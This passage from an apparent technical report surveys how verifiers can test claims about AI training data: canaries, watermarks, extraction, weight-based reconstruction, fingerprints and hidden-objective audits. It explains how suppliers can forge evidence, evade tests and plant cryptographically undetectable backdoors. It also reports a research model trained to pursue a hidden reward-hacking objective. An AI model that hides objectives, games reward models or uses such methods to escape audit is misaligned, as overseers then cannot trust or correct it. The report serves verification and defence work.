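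A verifier can also combine weak results from many canaries. If the publisher chose a separate number for each of 100 articles and the developer used none of the articles, about 50 of the numbers should rank in the better half. A count of 70 or more would be strong evidence that the developer had used the articles. The verifier could therefore detect their use even if the model had memorized none of the numbers well enough to rank it first.

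The bound fails if the canary affects other texts in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding a meaningless string in a web page's code, where readers will not notice and repeat it. But a developer's data-cleaning software might remove the string, and the test would then miss a page the developer had used.

The verifier must also confirm that the publisher chose the number before the model existed. Otherwise, a dishonest publisher could search for the number with the lowest loss under the finished model and claim to have planted it years ago. A dated commitment or an independently archived copy of the page would expose this. Canaries must also be in a corpus before the developer copies it, so they could help detect unauthorised use of future pathogen papers, but not of papers the developer collected without them.

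### Watermarked data

A watermark spreads the random signal through the text. In the method Zhang and colleagues describe, a secret random key divides the vocabulary into green and red tokens. The data's owner generates text with a language model that slightly favours green tokens. A model trained on this text may also favour green tokens, which the verifier can test by counting them in its output.

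Suppose that half the vocabulary is green, the suspected model writes 1,000 tokens, and the tokens are independent. A model unaffected by the watermark would produce about 500 green tokens. If the verifier counts 580, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is about one in 4 million. The verifier again doesn't need to know the training data to calculate this, because the randomness comes from the key.

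Zhang and colleagues report that earlier work could detect watermarked training data with high confidence when it made up as little as 5% of the training text. They also give an example passage with 28 green tokens. A human writer would be expected to use about 9, and the probability of a count as high as 28 is $7 \times 10^{-14}$. But the model in this example repeats a watermarked text word for word. A model that has learned only a slight preference for green tokens would have to generate much more text before the preference became clear.

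Watermarks suit text written by language models better than existing scientific papers, which someone would have to rewrite to add them. They could help show that a developer trained a new model on another model's outputs, which the tests of descent cannot detect. If all of the other model's outputs were watermarked, the new model might show the same preference. The verifier would still have to consider whether watermarked text had entered the training data through ordinary web pages without the developer's knowledge.

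### Verbatim extraction

A verifier can also show that a model reproduces a long passage from the suspected text. Zhang and colleagues describe a case from the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI in which ChatGPT was given the opening of an article about Russian bounties in Afghanistan and continued with the article's own words.

This also amounts to a ranking test, because the model has produced the real continuation instead of all the other plausible ones. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of prompts that the verifier tries and $\mathcal{U}$ the set of plausible outputs. If all those outputs are about equally likely beforehand, the false positive rate is at most roughly

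$$\frac{|\mathcal{P}|}{|\mathcal{U}|}$$

If a passage is 50 tokens long and each token has only two plausible values, there are about $10^{15}$ possible passages. A verifier who tried a million prompts would get the right passage by chance in about one of every billion such searches. Real text usually allows more choices, but some are much likelier than others, and nobody can count the plausible outputs exactly.

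The usual rules for such tests follow from the formula. The passage should be long and hard to guess, and the prompts should be short or unrelated to it. Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" doesn't show that a model was trained on that text, and neither does repeating a string already in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier extraction studies that followed these rules reported no sign of false positives.

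Extracting a passage shows that it was in the training data, but the developer may have got it from a quotation or an unauthorised copy. The source might not matter for the chat model, because if it reproduced several paragraphs of an excluded pathogen paper, the paper's text would have been in the data wherever the developer found it. Failure to extract a passage is weak evidence that it was excluded, because a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it.

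### Substitute data from weight changes

All these tests require the verifier to name a suspected item or to have marked it in advance. *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on image models, distinguishes membership inference, which means deciding whether a given item was in the training data, from data reconstruction, where the attacker has to search for the items using only the model. The search is especially hard for text because tokens cannot be adjusted gradually, as the numbers in an image can.

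In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) select existing texts from a large public collection rather than writing new ones. They assume the base model is available, so they can subtract its weights from the fine-tuned model's. They then look for texts for which training on them would move the base model's weights in the direction of the difference.

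Suppose a model has two weights, and fine-tuning changed them from (0, 0) to (3, 4). A training text that shifts the weights by (1, 0) moves them 0.6 units in the direction of the fine-tuning change, and a text that shifts them by (0, 1) moves them 0.8 units in that direction. Choosing only texts of the second kind, because they move the weights further in that direction, would leave the first weight at 0. Three texts of the first kind and four of the second would reproduce the change exactly.

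The method, called SELECT, therefore chooses texts for their combined effect:

1. For a classification task, the fine-tuned model labels every candidate text.
2. The program calculates how training on each labelled text would change the weights. It does this at the base model and at artificial checkpoints on the straight line between the two models.
3. It adds texts to the selection one at a time, so that their combined push points toward the fine-tuned model.
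4. The researchers fine-tune the base model on the selected texts and test how well it does the original task.

To save computation, SELECT uses only the gradient of the model's last layer and compresses it to 4,096 numbers. Morris and colleagues tested it on versions of GPT-2 with 355 million weights, each fine-tuned on 10,000 examples of a classification task. SELECT chose 1,000 texts from 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The table compares the accuracy of models trained on these texts, on randomly selected passages and on the original data.

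| Original task | Random passages | SELECT | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 news topics) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia (14 categories) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB (positive or negative reviews) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

The weight change contains information about the task, but the fine-tuned model's labels explain part of the success, since even random passages gave 65.6% on AG News. Choosing the texts with the highest individual scores gave only 48.0% because they were too similar to one another.

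SELECT also helped with Llama models fine-tuned on web documents. For the model with 3 billion weights, perplexity was 3.31 with random texts, 2.30 with SELECT and 2.01 with the original data. For the model with 1 billion weights, perplexity was 2.61 with SELECT and 2.63 with the most predictable texts, so comparing gradients added almost nothing.

However, a text can be a useful substitute for the original data without resembling it. Morris and colleagues measured the distance in meaning between the selected and the original texts. On AG News, it was only slightly lower for SELECT (1.07) than for random passages (1.11), compared with 0.685 when they replaced the whole selection with true examples. For the Llama models, the distance was nearly the same for every selection method, despite the large differences in perplexity.

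Accuracy also depends on the choice of candidate texts. In a further AG News test, it was 36.3% with film reviews as candidates, 79.2% with Wikipedia passages and 81.8% with AG News articles. A verifier who got 79% from Wikipedia might wrongly conclude that the developer had fine-tuned on Wikipedia rather than news. High accuracy shows only that the candidate pool contains texts that teach the same task, which may not be the real training data.

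Morris and colleagues also mixed the true fine-tuning data into the candidate pool. As its share rose from about 10% to 90%, the selected texts became more similar to the original data and accuracy rose. A verifier with a suspected corpus could therefore add it to a pool of neutral texts and see whether SELECT chose it unusually often. To use the result as evidence, the verifier would also need to know how often SELECT favours a similar corpus that the developer never used, but Morris and colleagues did not measure this.

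### Estimating the mixture

A verifier may care more about the proportions of different kinds of data than about individual texts. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates these proportions from the base model, the fine-tuned model and a small labelled sample of each kind of data.

WARP creates 15 artificial checkpoints between the two models. At each one, it measures how far training on each sample text would push the weights toward the fine-tuned model, as in the two-weight example. It then averages these measurements for each kind of data. If the developer fine-tuned mainly on sports news, the sports samples should push the weights further toward the fine-tuned model than the business samples do.

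The simplest version converts the average scores directly into proportions. A more accurate version uses a small neural network to predict the proportions from the scores at all 15 checkpoints. To train this predictor, the verifier must first fine-tune models on known mixtures from the same data source. Huang and colleagues used 32 such models to train each predictor and 8 others to test it.

The researchers fine-tuned BERT and a small GPT-2 on 5,000 examples at a time from four text datasets. The "kinds" of data were the datasets' own classes, such as news topics or review star ratings. The errors below are the average difference between the estimated and true share of each class, so 0.046 means 4.6 percentage points.

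| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Membership inference on sample texts | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP, direct conversion | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP, trained predictor | 0.046 | 0.104 |
| Trained predictor with real checkpoints | 0.074 | 0.121 |

The membership test in this comparison measures how much the loss on each sample text fell between the base model and the fine-tuned model, then counts the apparent members in each class. It worked well on BERT but was only slightly better than guessing equal shares on GPT-2. Even this may be optimistic, because Huang and colleagues chose the cutoff that gave the best detection accuracy, which a verifier could not do without knowing the true members.

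WARP's trained predictor had a lower average error than the membership test on both models. It did better with artificial checkpoints than with real ones. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because real training takes a noisy path, while the artificial checkpoints change smoothly. In their results, the membership test was more accurate than the direct conversion on BERT, although they write that the direct conversion outperformed every baseline.

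The trained predictor is weaker when there are more classes, which the averages don't show. On the Yahoo dataset, which has ten classes, its error on GPT-2 was 0.063, only slightly below the 0.069 from guessing equal shares. The membership test had a lower error than the predictor on both models, with 0.059 on GPT-2 and 0.029 on BERT. A large language model's training data can contain dozens of overlapping kinds of text, so the Yahoo results may predict performance in real use better than the averages do.

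WARP would also be poor at finding a small forbidden corpus. If pathogen papers made up 1% of the chat model's fine-tuning data, an average error of 5 or 10 percentage points would hide them. The verifier must also know which kinds of data to include. If the sample had classes for news, code and medicine but the developer had also used legal documents, WARP would still divide the total among those three classes.

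SELECT and WARP both need the right base model, which the tests of descent can help identify. Both methods have been tested only on fine-tuning, where the weight change comes from a limited amount of data. Huang and colleagues leave open whether a straight line is a useful substitute for the path of a model trained in several different stages.

### Descriptions of weight changes

A verifier could also have a language model describe what the weights contain, instead of comparing them with candidate texts. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, for this purpose. They fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model, each on a different known topic. They then trained the adapter so that a copy with the adapter attached would correctly name its training topic when asked.

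In one experiment, each fine-tuned copy of a model mentioned its topic only after receiving a secret three-digit code. For example, one copy of Qwen3-8B referred to American basketball when it received the code and otherwise behaved normally. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others. Another language model scored how closely each answer matched the true topic, from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the average score was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 when the researchers just asked the fine-tuned copies about their training.

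The adapter also found topics hidden behind invisible characters instead of a code, with an average score of 4.66. But it never learned to report the code itself, and an adapter trained specifically to do so failed in all 100 tests on each of five models. A verifier might therefore discover that a model has a hidden behaviour without learning which input triggers it.

A second adapter learned to summarise the news stories a copy had been fine-tuned on, with an average score of 4.22 on Qwen3-4B. Each adapter was almost useless for the other task, with the topic adapter scoring 1.25 on news stories and the news adapter scoring 1.22 on hidden topics. Goel and colleagues hope that larger and more varied training sets will fix this. For now, the verifier has to guess what kind of fine-tuning took place and produce thousands of similar examples. Real fine-tuning also often changes many behaviours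 at once.

A general-purpose language model needs no such preparation. According to Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Takehi and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of small neural networks and asked it what the networks had been trained to do. Kundu repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 5.5 on new networks. He wrote the grading rules in advance and included untrained networks to see whether Claude would invent a purpose for them.

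Claude recognised all ten untrained networks. It also named the right Atari game in 14 of 20 attempts, identifying Pong and Freeway every time but never Ms. Pac-Man. The weights showed which memory locations each network relied on, but Claude worked out the game partly by remembering what those locations meant from published maps of the console's memory.

Claude did much worse at identifying the training language, the question closest to a verifier's. Kundu trained three small language models, one each on Python code, English, and Japanese written in Roman letters, then removed the layers that connect the models to characters. In all 15 attempts, Claude correctly identified the component that helps a model copy repeated text, but it also answered "English" every time. In its own calculations, the Python model appeared to use about 75 to 100 distinct characters and the others only 26 to 38,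 which was a clue that the training data differed. Astra had named the right language in all six attempts on the original networks, so the failure may be specific to Claude or to Kundu's networks.

Claude did better at comparing two models. Kundu fine-tuned three pairs of 270-million-weight Gemma models so that one model in each pair answered correctly and the other agreed with the user's suggestion. Claude picked the agreeable model in all six attempts. But random guessing would get all three pairs right one time in eight. Claude was also told that exactly one model in each pair had this fault, and a verifier would rarely have a matched model without the fault to compare against.

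Claude's confidence helped predict whether its answers were right in some tests but not in others. On the Atari games, its confidence averaged 71% for right answers and 23% for wrong ones. In another test, Kundu gave Claude networks trained on four simple control tasks. He had added unused inputs and outputs so that all the networks had the same shape, which was that of a network for LunarLander, one of the four tasks. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts, and its confidence averaged about 82% when it was wrong, no lower than when it was right.

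## Weights altered by their supplier

Most of the forensic results so far come from models whose makers were not trying to mislead anyone, but a supplier that expects an examination can change the weights first. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) names two properties that a fingerprint of a model's origin needs. Robustness means that a derived model still resembles its source after someone modifies it. Uniqueness means that unrelated models do not resemble each other, even if they share an architecture. A supplier can undermine robustness by removing evidence of a model's origin, and uniqueness by creating false evidence of it. It can also add a behaviour that nobody can find by inspecting the weights.

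Claims of robustness depend on assumptions about the supplier. *RAFP* (2025), which proposes a fingerprint for tracing a model's descent, assumes that the supplier cannot pay for retraining on the scale of the original pretraining, wants to keep the model useful, and had no influence over that pretraining. These assumptions fit a company that copied a model to save money, but they fit poorly if the supplier is a government with its own data centres or a developer hiding something about its own pretraining.

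### Further training and unlearning

The tests of hidden units and training order showed that evidence of descent can last through extensive ordinary training, but some fingerprints fade faster. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares models by the internal activity associated with refusing harmful requests. Attacks that broke a model's safety training lowered its similarity to the original to about 0.5, while unrelated model families scored near zero. A score of 0.5 still suggests a relationship, but a verifier who had set a cutoff of 0.8 after studying only ordinary fine-tuned models would miss it.

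Unlearning can also remove the evidence that a developer used particular data, though the unlearning itself may be detectable. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) used WMDP, a dataset about hazardous knowledge, to make unlearned versions of several language models, then trained classifiers to distinguish these versions from the originals. For one unlearning method, RMU, a classifier that used the models' internal activations was almost always right.

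Such a trace in the hypothetical chat model would cast some doubt on the claim that its developer excluded the pathogen texts, because a model trained without them should have had less to unlearn. The developer could reply that the model had picked up dangerous knowledge from permitted biology texts. The trace would be a reason to ask for records but would not show that the claim was false.

### Distillation

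If a distilled model (the "student") started from its own random weights, weight-based tests of descent do not connect it with the model it imitates (the "teacher"). The student may also retain much less evidence of the teacher's training data.

Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned a Pythia teacher with 12 billion weights on a million web texts. They trained a student with 1.4 billion weights to match the teacher's probabilities on the same texts, and trained a third model, the same size as the student, on the texts in the ordinary way. A text counted as memorized if a model, given 50 tokens of it, could produce exactly the next 50. The researchers repeated the experiment with two other model families.

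| Share of the texts memorized | Pythia | OLMo-2 | Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.26% |
| Ordinary model of the student's size | 0.17% | 0.40% | 0.86% |
| Teacher | 0.33% | 8.90% | 3.45% |

The student had trained on all of these texts, yet it memorized less than half as many as the ordinary model. A verifier who relies on verbatim extraction is therefore more likely to miss data that a developer used to train a student. The student also inherited very little from the Pythia teacher, memorizing only 18 (0.9%) of the 1,955 texts that the teacher had memorized and the ordinary model had not.

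The passages that survive are also weak evidence. Both other models had memorized 676 of the 706 texts that the Pythia student memorized, and these shared texts tended to be unusually predictable, so extracting them proves less. Students trained on text the teacher wrote, instead of on its output probabilities, inherited 2.7 times as many of the teacher's own memorized texts.

*Poster* (2026), a preliminary study, tried to identify models distilled from another model, mainly with a Qwen teacher and a Llama student. Signals from single texts barely separated distilled models from independent ones, but combining the signals across a set of texts separated them perfectly. The verifier has to train comparison models for this test. With $M$ of them, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(M+1)$, so reaching 0.01 takes at least 99 comparison models.

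Distillation also obscures evidence of training data in image generators. In *Distributional Statistics Restore Training Data Auditability in One-step Distilled Diffusion Models* (2025), a test that could recognise a teacher's training images did little better than guessing on students that generate an image in a single step. The paper proposes comparing whole collections of images instead of testing them one at a time.

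The teacher's developer can also watermark the teacher's outputs. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that such watermarks make distillation much easier to detect. As with canaries, this only helps if the developer added the watermark before the supplier collected the text.

### Planted evidence of training data

Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, study an honest developer that collects its data from the web, where anyone can plant text. They judge membership tests leniently, counting a text as a member if the training data contained it or a close match, as measured by shared phrases, meaning or the number of edits between them.

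The specificity of a test for a text $x$ is the probability that it correctly reports no match when $x$ is not a member. Mangaokar and colleagues define robust specificity as the same probability after an opponent has replaced $b$ of the unrelated training texts with the most misleading ones available:

$$\text{RSpec}_b(x) = \Pr_D\left[\max_{D' \in \mathcal{B}_b(D)} T(x, f_{D'}) < \gamma \;\middle|\; x \text{ is not a member of } D\right]$$

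Here $T$ is the test's score, $\gamma$ is its cutoff, $f_{D'}$ is a model trained on $D'$, and $\mathcal{B}_b(D)$ is the set of datasets the opponent can create. The replacements must also be unrelated to $x$ under the agreed definition, so $x$ never becomes a member.

Mangaokar and colleagues show that a test's accuracy on clean data trades off against its robustness. A useful test must react when a close relative of $x$ is in the training data, but a text just outside the agreed definition can trigger the same reaction. In their experiments on fine-tuned language models, planted texts made existing tests do much worse than random guessing. Replacing one training text was enough to make a test miss a true member.

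A hostile outsider could therefore make it look as though the chat model's developer had trained on a pathogen paper. The developer could best defend itself with a committed dataset and a record that passes replay, because these would show which texts it had trained on.

Other planted traces come from training that really happened, but they could lead a verifier to blame the wrong party. A supplier could fine-tune the chat model on the pathogen texts, pass it on, and blame the developer. A membership test might then correctly detect that the model was trained on the texts. If the developer had published a fingerprint of the weights it released, a verifier could see that someone had changed them since.

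### The cost of a false origin

Whether a supplier can fake other kinds of evidence depends mainly on what it knows or can obtain.

| Evidence | What the supplier would need | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units in the same order as another model's | The other model's weights | Low |
| Predictions that follow another model's training order | The ordered training data | Training on much of that data in the same order |
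| Low loss on a random canary | The canary itself | A short fine-tuning run |
| Another model's watermark | Text from the watermarked model | Distillation |
| Another model's typical answers | The other model's answers to similar questions | Inexpensive fine-tuning |

The first three rows are inferences from how the tests work. The first row is consistent with the exact p-values of Zhu and colleagues, because their guarantee covers only a second model made independently of the first. A supplier who uses the first model's weights to rearrange an unrelated model breaks that condition. Zhu and colleagues' test based on matching activations should be harder to fool, because its result doesn't depend on the order of the units.

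The second row could mislead a verifier even if nobody is dishonest. If a research group trained a new model from scratch using another model's published data order, the new model's predictions should also follow that order, although it inherited no weights. Secrecy is the main protection for canaries. A supplier who does not know a random nine-digit number would have to guess it, so a publisher should keep its canaries secret until the verifier has a sealed copy of the weights.

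Researchers have demonstrated the last two kinds of forgery. *DITTO* (2025) reproduced one model's watermark in another's output, so that text could be attributed to the wrong model. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) found that inexpensive fine-tuning could make a weaker model pass for a stronger one in query-based identity tests. It argues that this would fail against an auditor with enough queries and a strong enough test.

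### Undetectable backdoors

The supplier may also have planted a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that it can use to slightly change any application so that the classifier approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size.

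Goldwasser and colleagues prove separate results for verifiers with different access.

| | Query access | Full access |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier can see | Answers to chosen inputs | All weights, the architecture and the training data |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer |
| Unproven assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard, or, for the second kind of network, a problem called sparse PCA is |
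| What the supplier tampers with | The model itself | Only the random numbers used in training |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on such functions. Lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, are the basis of several encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers.

The query-access result uses digital signatures. The supplier adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature, which only someone with the secret key can produce. A verifier who can read the weights might notice this component but could not find an input that activates it.

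The main full-access result concerns networks of the form

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\left(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\right)\right)$$

The training program draws the numbers $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and keeps them fixed, so it learns only the weights $w_i$. A dishonest supplier draws the random numbers from a distribution that looks normal but hides a secret direction. Moving an input slightly in that direction flips the sign of every cosine. A sum of 0.7 becomes about −0.7, so the classifier gives the opposite answer. Detecting the hidden direction without the key is at least as hard as solving the lattice problems.

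Goldwasser and colleagues state that the supplier otherwise runs the prescribed algorithm faithfully on the prescribed data. Publishing the random numbers does not expose the backdoor, because no efficient test can distinguish them from honestly generated ones.

### Verified randomness

The training record of such a model could be completely accurate. The declared data would lead from the recorded starting numbers to the released weights, and every replayed step would match bit for bit. Replay would not reveal that the supplier chose the starting numbers dishonestly, because it takes those numbers as given.

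A verifier can rule out this backdoor by checking where the random numbers used in training came from, even though it could never find the backdoor by examining the weights. If the numbers came from a fair random process, and replay or a proof confirms the rest of the training, then the model was trained honestly. The chance that fair random numbers would happen to contain a hidden direction for which the supplier holds the key is negligible.

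Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to prevent a developer from manipulating the random numbers used in training. The verifier can supply the numbers, the developer can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them together, which works as long as at least one server is honest. Choi and colleagues derive the random seed from the dataset, which should give similar protection because it leaves the developer very little choice of starting weights.

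This works best when the developer only supplies computing power for a standard procedure. A developer that also chooses the architecture, data and algorithm has other places to hide a backdoor, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case to future work. Fair random numbers also don't protect against poisoned examples in the declared dataset. For the chat model, the check would have to go back to the start of pretraining, because fine-tuning starts from existing weights.

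A verifier with only the finished weights cannot check the random numbers, but it could try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers can cancel the effect of small changes to the input. But the verifier must know roughly how large the backdoor's changes are, and too much noise makes the model less accurate. Further training is also unreliable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a supplier can turn any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but stays unchanged under gradient steps.

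### The limits of the theorem

The full-access theorem covers particular constructions and does not show that ordinary backdoors are undetectable. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the theorem applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. A later method covers arbitrary networks, including language models, but relies on a form of cryptographic obfuscation that is still impractical. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), another method gives language models backdoors, which no efficient algorithm can trigger without the key. This method does not make the backdoors fully undetectable to someone with the weights.

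In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note a further weakness in the lattice-based construction. Someone without the key can efficiently find manipulated inputs that are even more effective than the key holder's, so the key gives its owner no special power.

Their own construction gives the key holder a provable advantage and extends to networks with many layers. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$, and the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The key holder can change any input substantially while keeping the output almost the same. Only the first layer's random numbers differ from those used in honest training, so verified randomness would exclude this backdoor too.

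Even unlimited computing power barely helps a verifier detect the backdoor. When $n$ inputs are compressed to $m$ numbers, the statistical distance between backdoored and honest models is roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring smaller factors. For a million inputs and 100 numbers, this is about 0.01, so the best possible test would be right about 50.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

An honest developer could use the same construction to prove that it trained a model. It would reveal the key, and anyone could confirm with two queries that the key works. Nobody else could efficiently produce a valid key, even with all the weights. However, the developer has to plan for this before training, and current language models do not meet the construction's conditions on their layers.

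*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more general reply for backdoors that come from poisoned training data. It applies when the secret rule for triggering the backdoor affects training only through the labels on the examples. If ordinary training can teach the model this rule from 10,000 labelled examples, a verifier with 10,000 similar examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker cannot install it by poisoning the data. The argument does not cover the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, because they use the random numbers or change the model directly.

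Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, the backdoor fired if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the verifier's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. A harder rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret coefficients, added the results and checked the remainder after division by 1,024. Under that rule, the attacker's and verifier's models both stayed at about 50% accuracy, the same as guessing.

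The verifier in this experiment had correctly labelled examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor. A real verifier would usually have to find them first. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the input, and the verifier used an existing search method to find likely triggers from the backdoored model. For three to eight strings, it needed about three times as many examples as a verifier with perfect labels. With ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. Kaneko also limits the claim to reconstructing a rule, not discovering that a model has a backdoor, which auditors looking for hidden objectives usually have to do first.

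## Safety claims about training

Developers may make safety claims about what training included, such as safety fine-tuning or a named base model, or about what it left out, such as a hazardous corpus or any undeclared later training. They may also claim that training followed a procedure, for example that the total computing power stayed below a limit. Records and finished weights support some of these claims much better than others.

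### Inclusion and exclusion

Suppose a model's complete history has $N$ training steps, with data $d_t$ at step $t$, and let $C$ be a collection of texts. The two claims about $C$ are

$$\text{included: } d_t \cap C \neq \varnothing \text{ for some } t \qquad\quad \text{excluded: } d_t \cap C = \varnothing \text{ for every } t$$

A verifier can confirm the inclusion claim by replaying a single step on safety dialogues, getting the recorded weights, and connecting that step to the released model. The claim is then true whatever other training the developer did. To confirm the exclusion claim, the verifier has to account for all $N$ steps and establish that there were no others.

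The exclusion claim is the negation of the inclusion claim, so one reliable trace of the corpus refutes it. Forensic reconstruction can find traces but can't list a whole training history, so it is much better at detecting a false exclusion claim than at confirming a true one.

Further training also affects the two kinds of claim differently. If a model was trained on dataset D, every model fine-tuned from it has D in its history too. A claim that the pathogen corpus was left out covers only the training done so far, so anyone who trains the model further has to make the claim again.

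Inclusion is easier to establish than exclusion, partly because it is a weaker claim. A developer that fine-tuned on only ten safety dialogues can truthfully say that it did safety fine-tuning. A useful claim would give an amount, such as 100,000 dialogues, which the verifier could test with replay and the bound on skipped data. Confirming that amount still would not show whether the model became safer.

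Small words can turn an inclusion claim into an exclusion claim. A test of descent can support the claim "built on base model X", but "built only on X" also means that the developer did not average in another model's weights. Changing "at least" to "at most" does the same to a claim about computing power. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a model with 70 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens needed about $4.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations. A verifier with the finished file can count the weights but not the tokens, and training on five times as many tokens would have produced a file of the same size.

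The following table compares the evidence for each claim, assuming that the developer kept good records and that the verifier can test them.

| Claim | Developer's records | Finished weights without the developer's help |
|---|---|---|
| Included safety fine-tuning | Strong: replay of some steps, memorization tests on the others | Moderate: refusals and weight changes suggest it but do not identify the data |
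| Included a named base model | Strong: fingerprint of the base, replay from it | Strong if the base model's weights are available |
| Left out a hazardous corpus | Strong only with a complete record from random starting weights and a search of the data | A trace can refute the claim, but no test can confirm it |
| Left out undeclared later training | Strong: the released file matches the sealed final weights | Strong if the developer published a fingerprint, otherwise weak |
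| Kept total computing power below a limit | Moderate: the records give a total, but undeclared runs are missing from it | Very weak: the number of tokens is unknown |
| Kept graders from seeing the model's reasoning | Moderate to strong: logged grader inputs and tests on the graders | Very weak: too many other causes affect how a model reasons |

The row on later training is surprising because a verifier can check this exclusion claim with very little evidence. The final weights mark the end of the history, so a single fingerprint of them rules out any later change. Nothing comparable marks the beginning of a history that starts from someone else's base model.

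### The value of a negative result

Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer used the pathogen corpus. A forensic test detects such use 40% of the time and has a false positive rate of 1%. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the developer used the corpus after each possible result:

$$P(\text{used} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.40}{0.5 \times 0.40 + 0.5 \times 0.01} \approx 0.98$$

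$$P(\text{used} \mid \text{negative}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.60}{0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.99} \approx 0.38$$

A positive result is strong evidence that the developer used the corpus, since it is 40 times as likely if the developer did as if it did not. A negative result is weak evidence that the developer did not use the corpus. The test misses most developers who did, so a negative result is only about 1.6 times as likely from a developer who did not use the corpus as from one who did.

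A negative result would lower the probability of use from 50% to 5% only if the test detects use about 95% of the time. Lowering it to 1% would require a detection rate of 99%. No one could defend a claim that any of the membership tests on finished language models has a detection rate that high for an unknown developer.

Several weak tests could in principle replace a strong one if their errors were independent. Five negative results, each from a test with a 40% detection rate, would then lower the probability from 50% to about 8%. But tests on the same weights tend to fail together. If the developer used a low learning rate or distilled the model, extraction, loss comparisons and canaries could all give negative results for the same reason, and five such results might be little more informative than one.

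Evasion weakens negative results more than positive ones. If a supplier's changes to the weights cut the detection rate from 40% to 5%, a negative result would lower the probability only from 50% to 49%, while a positive result would still raise it to 83%. The verifier usually doesn't know whether anyone has tried to evade the test, so it doesn't know which detection rate applies.

Positive results are also uncertain, because false positives on ordinary text are hard to measure. If the true false positive rate in this example were 20% instead of 1%, a positive result would raise the probability that the developer used the corpus to only 67%. A low starting probability also limits what a positive result can show. At the original error rates, a verifier who initially thought there was only a 1% chance that the developer used the corpus should raise that estimate to about 29%. The verifier would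 then have good reason to ask for records but little basis for a penalty.

With a sealed training record, the verifier can make a negative result stronger by replaying more steps. Suppose the verifier sees a 50% chance that the developer falsified 1% of the steps. Replaying 300 random steps would expose this about 95% of the time, and exact replay should produce almost no false alarms, so a clean result would lower the probability to about 5%. It would not change the probability that the developer carried out an unrecorded run.

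### Audits for hidden objectives

A developer may also want to claim that training did not give the model a hidden objective, which is an aim the model pursues without disclosing it. This exclusion claim is about what the model learned, and it is harder to define than one about data because it can't be stated as a list of forbidden texts.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective when they knew nothing about it. They trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score outputs during training, and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

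The result fits the idea that deeper access helps, but it can't show whether the weights or the data made the difference, since no team had one without the other. Four teams is also a small sample. If access had no effect and exactly one team was going to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. The teams may also have differed in skill and choice of tools.

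Separating the effects of the two kinds of access would take several teams in each of four groups, with access to weights only, data only, both or neither. Even with two groups of three teams, a perfect split between success and failure in the expected direction would occur by chance one time in 20. The researchers had also planted the model's hidden objective, so they could tell the teams whether they were right. In a real audit, a team that found nothing would have no such way to check whether it had missed something.

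Access also varies between later audits, though not as part of an experiment. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer Zvi describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside organisations in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six in the company for four months to assess four claims, including "Training did not incentivize subversion". The team will have access to selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions in training, and output from OpenAI's monitoring systems.

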